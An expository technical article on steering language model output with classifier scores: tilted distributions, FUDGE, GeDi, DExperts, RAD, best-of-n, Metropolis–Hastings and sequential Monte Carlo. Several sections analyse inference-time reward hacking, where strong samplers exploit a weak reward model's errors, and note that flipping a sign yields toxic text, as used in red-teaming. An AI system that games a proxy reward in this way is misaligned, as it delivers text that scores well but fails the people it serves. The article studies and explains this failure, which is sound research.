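# Gradient-free control of toxicity and other attributes in generated text, and how reward-guided samplers exploit weak reward models

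## Steering text with a score

Gradient-free control methods change what a language model writes without retraining it. A scoring program, usually a classifier, scores each candidate text for some attribute, such as toxicity, sentiment or fluency, and a sampling procedure favours the candidates that score well. The procedure uses only the score, whereas a gradient-based method also uses the gradient, which is how the score would change if the text or the model's internal state shifted slightly.

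Part of the appeal of steering text with a score is that the same model can be used with a toxicity classifier or a sentiment classifier without retraining. But classifiers make mistakes, and a sampler that searches hard for high scores finds text that the classifier wrongly scores highly as well as text that users want. Users can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

### A language model as a distribution over texts

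The base model is the model being controlled, and its weights stay fixed throughout. It assigns a probability p(x) to every sequence x of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Generating text means drawing a sequence at random according to these probabilities. Most language models do this from left to right. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary given the text so far, draws one, and appends it. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is p(x).

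A diffusion language model starts with a mask in every position and refines the whole passage over many steps, using context from both sides at each step. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) used one such model, MDLM, to write 100-token continuations in 50 steps. Halfway through, a diffusion model can already produce a rough guess at the whole passage for a classifier to score, whereas a left-to-right model has produced only the beginning.

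The classifier takes a text x and returns p(a | x), an estimate of the probability that x has attribute a. It is usually trained on hand-labelled texts.

### The tilted distribution

The simplest form of control is a ban. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The ban sets the probability of every text containing a curse word to zero, then scales up the rest so that the total is one again. The clean texts keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

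Toxicity and sentiment come in degrees, and for them the usual target is softer. Write r(x) for the reward, the score that the sampler favours. The tilted distribution multiplies each text's base probability by an exponential of its reward:

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

Here λ, the steering strength, sets how heavily the reward counts, and Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) over all texts, which makes the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0, the distribution is the same as the base model's. As λ grows, probability shifts toward high-scoring texts, and in the limit it is all on the text with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this limit is undesirable even with a perfect reward, since the model would produce the same text every time.

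Nobody can compute Z in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ passages of 100 tokens. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even one next token exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation. But Z cancels when we compare the probabilities of two texts, and an approximate sampler needs only such comparisons. It can draw several finished texts and choose among them or, in particle methods, copy some unfinished texts and drop others during generation.

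### Bayes' rule at λ = 1, and something stronger at λ = 10

If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's output, r(x) = log p(a | x), and λ = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and the formula becomes p(x) · p(a | x) / Z. This is Bayes' rule for p(x | a), the distribution of the base model's texts that have the attribute. Z is p(a), the share of the base model's output that has the attribute.

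The conditioning is exact if p(a | x) is the right probability for every text. Calibration, which people usually check, is a little weaker. It means, for example, that 70% of the base model's texts with a score of 0.7 have the attribute. A calibrated classifier gives each score level its correct share of the steered output, but it cannot separate toxic texts from harmless ones with the same score.

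Experimenters often set λ to 10, which raises the classifier's probability to the tenth power. Suppose the base model gives two texts the same probability, and the classifier gives the first 0.99 and the second 0.5. The tilted distribution favours the first text by about 2 to 1 at λ = 1 and by about 926 to 1 at λ = 10.

p(a | x)¹⁰ is the chance that ten independent readers would all report the attribute, if each did so with probability p(a | x). Here a single classifier supplies all ten judgments, so any error it makes on a text counts ten times. Suppose it mistakenly gives a harmless text 0.99 and gives a toxic one 0.80. The harmless text then has an edge of 1.24 to 1 at λ = 1, and of 8.4 to 1 at λ = 10.

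Researchers differ on how strongly to weight the score. In *FUDGE*, which reweights each next token, Yang and Klein (2021) note that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would be a trivial way to strengthen control. They choose not to because it departs from Bayes' rule. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues fixed λ at 10 for all their toxicity experiments, using the log-probability of the toxic class as the reward. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used 10 to steer text for quality and similar settings for toxicity.

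The stronger target is also harder to check. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, generated toxic stories with a small model. With the exponent at 1, they could get exact samples by drawing from the base model and rejecting most of the results, then use those samples to measure how close each method came to its target. They had no exact samples with the exponent at 10, and gave a single story as an illustration.

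### Measuring how far the text has moved

The standard measure of the distance between a steered distribution q and the base model p is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q puts more weight on texts that are rare under p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A toxicity classifier flags about 0.3% of MDLM's unsteered text. If a filter kept only the flagged texts, in their original proportions, the KL divergence of its output from the base model would be log(1/0.003), or about 5.8 nats. The value would be the same if the flags were wrong, because KL divergence measures how far the output has moved from the base model, not whether the steering achieved its aim.

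The tilted distribution has a special place here, because it buys the most reward for a given amount of movement. Suppose every nat of divergence costs 1/λ units of reward, and look for the q with the best balance. Substituting the definition of p_λ gives, for any q,

E_q[r] − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p) = (1/λ) · ( log Z − KL(q ‖ p_λ) )

where E_q[r] is the average reward under q. On the right, log Z does not depend on q, and the other term is smallest, at zero, exactly when q equals p_λ. So the tilted distribution is the unique best answer. Korbak and colleagues used this identity to show that a common recipe for fine-tuning language models on human feedback, maximising reward minus a KL penalty, aims at the same distribution that Bayesian updating would give, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof in a few lines. The identity also shows what λ = 10 means in these terms. Raising a text's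 score from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.095 to its log-probability reward, which justifies a tenth of a nat of movement at λ = 1 and nearly a whole nat at λ = 10. All of this holds for whatever reward one plugs in, good or bad.

Most experiments use perplexity to measure fluency. Perplexity is the exponential of a reference language model's average surprise per token, where surprise is −log p(token | preceding text). A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With GPT-2-XL as the reference, Singhal and colleagues measured a perplexity of 85.3 for unsteered text from MDLM and 14.1 for text from GPT-2-medium, a left-to-right model.

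Perplexity is a rough guide to fluency. Yang and Klein had models complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets and also scored the original lines. Shakespeare's lines had a perplexity of 333.8, against 44.3 for uncontrolled GPT-2-medium. The reference model was trained on modern English, so it gives high perplexity to unfamiliar text as well as bad text. Perplexity can also serve as the reward, as in one of the two tasks that Yadala Chanchu and colleagues studied, but then it is no longer an independent check on fluency.

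### Why leave the gradient out

Text is made of discrete tokens, which cannot change by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so a text's score has no ordinary derivative with respect to the text. One workaround is to feed the scorer a blend of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a network. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that this gives a reward model inputs outside the distribution it was built for. The usual alternative, the straight-through estimator, scores real tokens and passes the gradient back as if the step from continuous values to tokens did not exist.

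Access to gradients is often the more practical obstacle, because many classifiers are available only through an interface that returns a score. Some rewards also have no useful gradient. Singhal and colleagues steered with a trigram model, which scores text from counts of three-token sequences, and Yang and Klein defined success in their couplet task by a rule-based check of metre and rhyme.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, an early gradient-based method. At each token, PPLM uses the classifier's gradient to shift the base model's stored activations toward the attribute, then draws the next token from the altered model. It also includes terms that keep the text close to what the base model would write, because steering without them soon produced "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples".

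Gradient methods remain in use. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses reward-model gradients during decoding. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) is a borderline case between gradient-based and gradient-free methods, since it uses an estimate of how toxicity changes with the input embeddings. Gradient-free methods are more general but need more computation, because without a gradient to guide them they must draw many candidates and discard most of them.

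### Why so many experiments make text more toxic

The formula can steer text toward an attribute or away from it. Zhao and colleagues warn that changing one sign could turn a sampler for harmless text into one for harmful text. Some methods have results in both directions. *ILRR* (2026), which steers diffusion language models by modifying their internal states, includes one experiment that raises toxicity and another that lowers it.

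The target distribution depends on how one reverses the direction, though. At λ = 10, flipping the sign of log p(toxic | x) favours a text with a toxicity score of 0.001 over one with 0.01 by ten billion to one, even though most people would call both harmless. Rewarding log p(non-toxic | x) favours the first text by only about 1.1 to 1. Two methods described as "detoxification at λ = 10" could therefore have quite different target distributions.

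Researchers often test samplers by raising toxicity, mainly because toxic output is rare. When about 3 texts in 1,000 are flagged, only a sampler that searches well will noticeably raise that rate. Some targets are far rarer. When Zhao and colleagues asked for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, plain rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Raising toxicity is also useful for red-teaming, in which developers deliberately look for a model's bad outputs before releasing it. Singhal and colleagues give this as their motive.

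A good result on this test is evidence that a sampler can find rare high-scoring text, but it is weaker evidence about detoxification. Raising toxicity goes wrong when the classifier gives harmless text a high score, whereas lowering it goes wrong when the classifier gives toxic text a low score, and a classifier can make few errors of one kind and many of the other.

### Proxy reward, true reward and weak reward models

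So far r(x) has stood for the scorer's output. Khalaf and colleagues call this the proxy reward, the signal that the method computes and uses. It stands in for the true reward, or gold reward, such as whether people would find the text toxic.

The true reward is itself somewhat imprecise, because it averages the judgements of people who disagree. Korbak and colleagues collect figures from studies in which people judged which of two texts was better. Annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one study and 72% in another, and agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from 63% to 77%. These studies measured agreement about quality, and people may find it easier or harder to agree about toxicity.

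Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking for methods with a parameter, such as λ or the number of candidates, where increasing it raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. Reward hacking occurs when, past some value of the parameter, the average true reward falls while the other two keep rising. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimated the item's value. They also prove when this must happen, under certain assumptions. The definition is stricter than everyday usage. If the proxy reward climbs quickly and the true reward climbs slowly, the classifier overstates the improvement, but that doesn't yet show reward hacking. Showing it requires measuring the true reward at several values of the parameter, and most papers on toxicity steering have only additional classifiers to measure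 with.

A reward model can be weak in several ways, with different effects. It may be inaccurate, so that some harmless texts score higher than toxic ones, which hurts any method that favours high scores. It may rank texts correctly but be miscalibrated, returning 0.99 where 0.7 would be right. This doesn't affect a procedure that only keeps the top-scoring candidate, because the order is unchanged, but it distorts the tilted distribution, which depends on the size of the score, magnified by λ. Or it may work well on text like its training data and badly elsewhere. Steering makes this last problem worse, because each further nat of KL divergence takes the output further from the base model's ordinary text. Accuracy on a standard test set is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier works on steered text.

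Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways control can fail. The target distribution can misrepresent what people want, or the sampler can fail to reach the target. Better sampling helps only with the second. When the reward model is weak, a poor sampler stays close to the base model, so its output reflects few of the reward model's errors. A good sampler reaches the target distribution and reproduces those errors.

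## Reweighting the next token and selecting finished texts

A sampler can use the scorer before choosing each token or only on finished texts. Scoring before each token wastes less computation, because the sampler can avoid a toxic sentence before generating it. But the scorer then has to predict how an unfinished text will end, and that prediction can be inaccurate even if the scorer classifies finished texts well. Scoring only finished texts removes the need for prediction, but the sampler has to generate many texts that it then discards.

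### Multiplying by an attribute probability

FUDGE applies Bayes' rule one token at a time. Write s for the text so far and v for a candidate next token, so that sv is the text with v appended. Yang and Klein draw the next token from

p(v | s, a) ∝ p(v | s) · p(a | sv)

In FUDGE, the base model supplies p(v | s), the probability of the next token v given the prefix s. A separate classifier uses only the prefix and that token to estimate p(a | sv), the probability that the finished text will have attribute a. Earlier methods of this kind estimated whether the text already had the attribute. For example, one line of a couplet had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed too early, so FUDGE produced "pretty" first, and "clear" fell on the tenth.

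To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after every token and give each prefix the label of the whole text. During generation, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most likely next tokens and multiplies each one's probability by the classifier's score for the prefix with that token appended. It then rescales the products to sum to one and samples the next token from them. FUDGE needs the base model's output probabilities but not its weights, so a user can swap in a larger model that splits text into the same tokens. According to Yang and Klein, the output may lack the attribute because the classifier only estimates p(a | sv) and because the cutoff at 200 excludes some tokens.

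Scoring 200 candidates at every step is affordable only with a small classifier. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. Their scorer is itself a small language model, trained to write in either of two classes depending on a code at the start of the text. GeDi runs it twice per step, once with the code c for the wanted class and once with the code c̄ for the unwanted one. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into

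p(c | sv) = p(sv | c) / ( p(sv | c) + p(sv | c̄) )

An ordinary left-to-right classifier would need a separate run for each token in the vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that their method, GeDi, needs about 10,000 times less computation for typical vocabularies. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, generation took 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with the gradient-based PPLM.

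Comparing the two runs also cancels whatever they have in common. A scorer trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the comparison does not push the base model toward writing about films.

GeDi departs from Bayes' rule in several ways. It raises p(c | sv) to a power ω greater than one and removes many tokens with a low class probability. It also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text so far, so the result reflects the average evidence per token instead of the total. Krause and colleagues call the weighting and filtering rules heuristics that worked well but may not be optimal. They note that language models used as classifiers tend to be less accurate than models trained only to classify, so they add a classification objective to the scorer's training.

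### Adding to the logits

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding a number to a token's logit therefore multiplies its probability by the exponential of that number, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

DExperts steers by adding to logits, and it has no classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, fine-tuned an "expert" language model on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

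softmax( z + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

This is the same as multiplying p(v | s) by (p⁺(v | s) / p⁻(v | s))^α and rescaling. The multiplication raises a token's weight if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. Liu and colleagues set α to 2 for detoxification. Before applying this adjustment, they restrict the base model's distribution to its more likely tokens, so the other two models can't bring back a token that is improbable under the base model.

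DExperts runs two extra models for each token and needs only the base model's outputs. Liu and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-3 through an interface that returned only the top 100 log-probabilities at each step. They also tried using the base model as the expert, which makes the logits (1 + α)z − αz⁻.

The ratio p⁺/p⁻ serves as a score here, and it reflects every difference between the two sets of comments. If the toxic comments were mostly about football, the anti-expert would learn to write about football, and DExperts would steer away from football as well as insults. Liu and colleagues took both sets from the same source, which limits the problem but can't remove it.

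Reward-Augmented Decoding, or RAD, by Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, goes back to a trained scorer. At each step it takes the k most likely tokens, appends each to the text, and has a reward model rate the k results between 0 and 1. With ρ for these ratings, the next token comes from

softmax( z + β ρ )

Since the ratings differ by at most one, the reward can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^β. Multiplying a token's probability by a classifier's probability has no such limit, because a classifier that wrongly returns a value near zero almost eliminates the token.

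Deng and Raffel chose a left-to-right reward model to reduce computation. In such a model, a token's internal representation doesn't depend on later tokens, so RAD can store the existing representations and compute only the new token's. In a model that reads in both directions, such as BERT, a new token changes the representations of all the others, so the model must process the whole text again. For m tokens with k candidates each, storing the representations reduces the number of tokens the reward model processes from order km² to order km. With 100 tokens and 20 candidates each, the number falls from 101,000 to 2,000. The stored representations take up GPU memory, which slows generation somewhat.

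The scorer's share of the total computation depends mainly on its size relative to the base model. Deng and Raffel calculate that RAD, with GPT-2 Small as its reward model, multiplies the computation needed for generation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but only by 1.03 for LLaMA 65B. The factors are 1.9 and 1.01 for GeDi, and 3.0 and 1.02 for DExperts. PPLM needs four times as much computation as plain generation with either base model, because it computes gradients through the base model itself.

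Later reward models don't need a separate run for each candidate. The models in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) and *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) process the prefix once and return a score for every token in the vocabulary.

### One next-token choice

Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbours are" and only three candidates remain after the cutoff. The base model gives "friendly" a probability of 0.50, "loud" 0.30 and "idiots" 0.20. A prefix classifier estimates the chance of a non-toxic ending at 0.98, 0.90 and 0.10, respectively. FUDGE multiplies each pair of numbers to get 0.49, 0.27 and 0.02, then divides these by their sum, 0.78, to get the new probabilities.

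In the DExperts example, the expert assigns "friendly" twice the probability that the anti-expert does, "loud" the same probability, and "idiots" a tenth of the anti-expert's probability. With α = 2, the multipliers are 4, 1 and 0.01. The RAD example uses the classifier's outputs as ratings, with β = 5. The GeDi column uses the same outputs with ω = 3 and leaves out the filter.

| Next token | Base model | FUDGE | GeDi, ω = 3 | DExperts, α = 2 | RAD, β = 5 |
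|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.500 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.869 | 0.711 |
| loud | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.317 | 0.130 | 0.286 |
| idiots | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

All four rules favour the same token, but the probability they leave for "idiots" varies about ninetyfold. The sentence might have continued harmlessly, as in "idiots, my uncle says, but they've been kind to me". The classifier scores only the first five words, so its 0.10 is an average over possible endings. If that average is wrong, the sampler loses the harmless endings too, and no later step can recover them.

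### Why this does not sample from the tilted distribution

Each of these methods multiplies the next token's probability by some weight and then rescales. Write s₀ for the prompt, s₁ for the prompt plus one token, and so on up to the full text x = s_m. Let w(s_t) be the weight at step t. Let N(s_{t−1}) be the total that the method divides by at that step, which depends on the text so far. The probability of producing x is then

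q(x) = p(x) · [ w(s₁) / N(s₀) ] · [ w(s₂) / N(s₁) ] · … · [ w(s_m) / N(s_{m−1}) ]

In DExperts, the weights multiply together to (p⁺(x) / p⁻(x))^α, which is exactly the factor for a tilted distribution with reward log(p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)) and λ = α. But DExperts doesn't sample from that distribution, because the totals it divides by differ from text to text. When almost everything the base model might write next has a low weight, N is small, and dividing by it scales the next-token probabilities back up to a total of one without lowering the probability of the prefix that led there.

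A ban is the simplest example. Suppose the base model opens half its replies with "Honestly" and half with "Thanks", and that 10% of endings are clean after "Honestly" and 90% after "Thanks". Among all clean replies, 10% open with "Honestly". A sampler that blocks a token only when no clean ending is left keeps both openings at 50%, because both can still end cleanly, and then picks a clean ending. Every reply is clean, but 50% of them open with "Honestly" instead of 10%. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe this form of blocking as widely deployed for producing structured output such as JSON.

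There is a weight that makes the token-level method exact. Define

F(s) = the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the base model's endings of s

If w = F, the total N(s) equals F(s), because averaging over the next token and then over the rest is the same as averaging over all endings at once. Each total then cancels the weight from the previous step, leaving F(x) / F(s₀), which equals exp(λ r(x)) / Z, as the tilted distribution requires. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls F the expected future potential and states the same condition. In the ban example, F is 0.1 for "Honestly" and 0.9 for "Thanks", which gives the right shares.

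At λ = 1, with the classifier's log-probability as the reward, F(s) is the probability that the finished text has the attribute. FUDGE's classifier estimates this probability, so FUDGE would be exact with a perfect classifier and no cutoff. For stronger steering, even a perfect forecast of the attribute is not enough, because F(s) also depends on how the scores of the possible endings vary. Suppose every ending of one prefix scores 0.5, while half the endings of a second prefix score 1 and the other half score 0. A prefix classifier gives both prefixes 0.5, and raising that to the tenth power, as in GeDi's rule with ω = 10, leaves them equal. But the tilted distribution at λ = 10 raises each ending's score to the tenth power before averaging, which gives about 0.001 for the first prefix and 0.5 for the second, so it favors the second by 512 to 1.

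Real forecasts can be much worse, because some methods score prefixes with a reward model trained only on finished texts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such training leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined. A model that gave every prefix a score of zero and every finished text the right score would fit its training data perfectly. A token-level sampler using that model would follow the base model unchanged until the last token.

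Rashid and colleagues address this by training the reward model on prefixes, labelling each pair of prefixes with the preference between the full texts. They show that this makes the scores meaningful but does not recover the tilted distribution. The resulting next-token rule is proportional to the ratio of two tilted distributions, one over prefixes of length t and one over prefixes of length t − 1. These distributions are not consistent with each other in general, so the rule does not generally come from a single distribution over whole texts.

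The training texts also matter, because F averages over the base model's endings. For the couplet task, Yang and Klein trained their classifiers on 10 million samples from the base model. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's toxicity model on 2 million human comments. A scorer trained on human comments learns how commenters tend to finish a sentence that starts badly, and a language model may finish it differently.

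One can partly fix the distribution by drawing several texts and weighting each to offset how much the local rule over- or under-produces it. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes how to do this for bans. The weights correct for the rescaling at each step, but not for errors in the final reward.

### Rejection sampling

Selecting among finished texts requires no forecast, only the score of each completed text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) presents this approach and token-level reweighting as parallel algorithms, with the token-level one needing an approximation to F at every step.

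Rejection sampling draws a text x from the base model and accepts it with probability

exp( λ ( r(x) − r_max ) )

where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the text, it draws another. The chance of drawing and then accepting x is proportional to p(x) · exp(λ r(x)), so the accepted texts follow the tilted distribution exactly. If the reward is log p(a | x), the highest possible value is zero and the acceptance probability is simply p(a | x)^λ. At λ = 10, the sampler accepts a text with a score of 0.5 about once in a thousand draws.

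*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this rule to collect training data, with 1/β in place of λ. It recommends a small β, which means strong steering, only when the reward model is accurate and robust.

The method needs only samples and a program that assigns each whole text a number. How many samples it must draw depends on how rare the accepted texts are. If a classifier flags 3 texts in 1,000, a filter that keeps only flagged texts needs about 330 draws for each one it keeps. A filter that removes flagged texts keeps 997 of every 1,000, so rejecting toxic text can require very few extra draws when the base model seldom produces it.

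Filtering also raises the model's perplexity on ordinary text only slightly. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) considers a filter that accepts every text with probability at least ε, however badly the text scores. The filtered model then gives each text at least ε times its original probability, so the average loss on a document of n tokens rises by at most ln(1/ε)/n. For ε = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the rise is at most 0.046 nats per token, or less than 5% in perplexity. This bound holds even if the classifier is wrong and the filter removes 99% of some harmless kind of text, so a small change in perplexity is poor evidence that a filter removes only what it should.

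*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) applies a variant of rejection sampling to one segment of text at a time, so each rejection discards a segment instead of a whole text. The scorer must evaluate prefixes, as in token-level methods, but fewer of them.

### Best-of-n

Rejection sampling may run for a long time before it accepts a text. Best-of-n instead draws a fixed number, n, of complete texts independently, scores each, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward or, for detoxification, the lowest toxicity score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. The n draws can run in parallel.

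In this procedure, n replaces λ as the control on the strength of selection. Only the ranking of the scores matters. If no scores tie, the winner outranks on average a share n/(n + 1) of what the base model writes, which is 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16 and 98% at n = 64. The gains shrink as n grows, but each additional text takes as much compute to generate as the one before. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) addresses this trade-off. Soft best-of-n is a variant that picks among the n texts at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely.

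Best-of-n can only choose from the texts the base model produces. If 3 texts in 1,000 have the attribute, a batch of 100 contains at least one about 26% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 95% of the time. Finding a good text is harder when the texts are long. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses texts whose reward is a sum over independent parts. Good and bad parts average out as the text grows, so the number of samples needed for a fixed gain per part increases exponentially with length. A token-level method avoids this problem because it selects at every step.

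The scorer's errors affect the output when the sampler picks the highest-scoring text. Suppose one text in 10,000 mistakenly gets a higher score than any text that deserves a high one. The sampler will return such a text whenever the batch contains one. With best-of-16, that happens about once in 600 batches. With best-of-10,000, it happens 63% of the time, even though the classifier is equally accurate in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that a larger n may make a reward model's errors easier to exploit.

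### Editing a text and accepting by a ratio

Best-of-n generates each text from scratch. Metropolis–Hastings sampling instead edits one text repeatedly, so it can build on a good partial result while still scoring only whole passages. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) is one application of this idea to text.

The method needs no new training. Mireshghallah and colleagues give each text x an energy, which is a weighted sum of scores from existing models, and lower energy means a better text. For generation from a prompt, the energy is

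E(x) = E_BERT(x) + α · ( −log p(a | x) )

The method computes E_BERT, which measures how well-formed the text is, by masking each position in turn, adding up the logits BERT gives the actual tokens, and reversing the sign. The classifier supplies the other term. The sampler aims to draw texts in proportion to exp(−E(x)), which equals exp(−E_BERT(x)) · p(a | x)^α. This is a tilted distribution with steering strength α, but with a BERT score in place of the base model's probability. For rewriting tasks, the method adds terms that penalise distance from the original sentence.

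Sampling begins with the prompt followed by a fixed number of masks. At each step, the sampler masks a random position outside the prompt, and BERT proposes a token for it. Call the current text x, the edited text y, and the probability of proposing y from x g(y | x). The sampler accepts the edit with probability

min( 1, [ exp(−E(y)) · g(x | y) ] / [ exp(−E(x)) · g(y | x) ] )

and otherwise keeps x. As before, the unknown constant Z cancels.

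Suppose an edit lowers the energy by 1, which multiplies the acceptance ratio by 2.72. BERT gave the new token a probability of 0.30 and would give the old one 0.05 in the same position. The proposal terms therefore multiply the ratio by 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, and the sampler accepts the edit 45% of the time. Without the proposal terms, the output would contain too many of the tokens that BERT proposes often. Once the texts follow the target distribution, these terms make moves from x to y as frequent as moves from y to x, so further editing leaves that distribution unchanged. The texts are guaranteed to follow the target only in the long run, and a short chain may still be far from it.

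The sampler makes 8 to 15 passes over the positions, depending on the task. For 20 tokens, 8 passes mean 160 proposals, each of which needs a classifier score and a new value of E_BERT. Mireshghallah and colleagues report 8 seconds per 20-token text, compared with 0.4 seconds for FUDGE and 16 for PPLM. The sampler can use any existing classifier, since the classifier always scores a full-length text. But that score influences every decision to accept or reject an edit, so the sampler favors an edit that raises the score by mistake as much as it favors a real improvement.

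Changing one token at a time can also trap the sampler. To get from "How are you?" to "How art thou?", it would have to pass through the ungrammatical "How art you?", which it will probably reject. In *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) instead prompt a language model, Flan-T5-XXL, to rewrite the whole sentence at each step, which also allows its length to change. In a test on paraphrases of a 13-token sentence, 10 whole-sentence proposals gave energies closer on average to those of exact samples than 130 single-token proposals did. Similar average energies don't prove that the texts follow the right distribution, though.

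Forristal and colleagues changed the standard acceptance rule because Flan-T5-XXL often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the sampler down. To make real edits easier to accept, they replaced g(x | y), the probability of getting back from the new sentence to the old one, with g(x | x), the probability of leaving the old sentence as it is. If the model repeats its input half the time but would reverse a particular edit only once in a thousand, the replacement makes the acceptance ratio 500 times larger. Moves in the two directions no longer balance in general, so the sampler isn't guaranteed to reach its target distribution. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is approximate and report that it worked well in practice.

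They also run 10 chains from the same sentence and return the result with the lowest energy. This best-of-10 selection favours texts that the classifier overrates. They gave the classifier's log-probability a weight of 20 in most experiments and 40 in one, where 20 had changed the style of too few sentences. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) stays closer to sampling. It uses a Markov chain to draw a series of texts from the tilted distribution, then chooses an answer by comparing them with one another, for example by majority vote, instead of taking the one with the highest reward.

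### Editing activations

Activation editing steers a model without using a reward during generation. The usual rule is h ← h + αv, where h is the model's internal state at some layer, v is a direction associated with the attribute, and α sets the strength. Developers often get v by comparing the model's states on texts with and without the attribute. *ILRR* is a form of activation editing that recomputes the direction at each step. It takes a reference text with the desired attribute, masks it to the same degree as the text in progress, and runs both through the diffusion model. It then averages each text's states over neighbouring positions and moves the text in progress toward the reference by a fraction of the difference. This requires one extra parallel model run per step and access to the model's internals, but no classifier. The sampler therefore has no score to exploit during generation.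 Errors come instead from the reference text, whose states carry its topic and style as well as its toxicity or sentiment. A classifier can still influence the result if developers use its scores to choose the layers or the strength.

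## Resampling unfinished texts

Best-of-n generates every candidate to the end, even when the first few words have ruled it out. Token-level reweighting acts earlier, but it works on a single text and can't abandon it if it looks unpromising. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends in parallel several unfinished texts, called particles, and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones.

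Let ψ(s) be an estimate of how well a text that starts with s will score once it is finished. For now it can be any positive number. The sampler extends each of its N particles by drawing a next token from the base model. It then gives each particle the weight ψ(new prefix) / ψ(old prefix), which is above one when the estimate has risen. Next, it resamples by drawing N particles from the current N, with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so a particle with a high weight may be drawn several times and one with a low weight may be dropped. The weights are then reset to be equal, and the next round begins. At the last token, exp(λ r(x)) replaces ψ for the finished text x.

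Multiplying the weights that one text x collects on its way from the prompt s₀ to the end gives

[ ψ(s₁) / ψ(s₀) ] · [ ψ(s₂) / ψ(s₁) ] · … · [ exp(λ r(x)) / ψ(s_{m−1}) ] = exp(λ r(x)) / ψ(s₀)

The estimates in the middle cancel, and ψ(s₀) is the same for every particle, so only the factor in the tilted distribution remains. A bad estimate therefore doesn't change the distribution that the sampler approaches as N grows, but it does affect how many particles the sampler needs to get close. This result is less reassuring when N is small, and Singhal and colleagues and Yadala Chanchu and colleagues steer text with four or eight particles.

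### Why this finds rare text sooner

Suppose a text can be toxic only if it takes one rare turn in its first half and another in its second, each with a 1 in 20 chance. One text in 400 takes both turns, so a batch of 20 independent texts has a 4.9% chance of containing such a text.

Suppose we run 20 particles and resample once, at the midpoint, with a score that detects the first turn. At least one particle has taken that turn 64% of the time. Resampling then replaces all 20 particles with copies of the successful ones, and each copy can take the second turn independently. At least one does so with probability 64% again, so the whole procedure succeeds 41% of the time. Best-of-n would need about 210 texts to match that rate.

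The gain depends entirely on the midpoint score. If that score were random noise, resampling would copy particles at random, and the final batch would contain fewer distinct texts than best-of-20.

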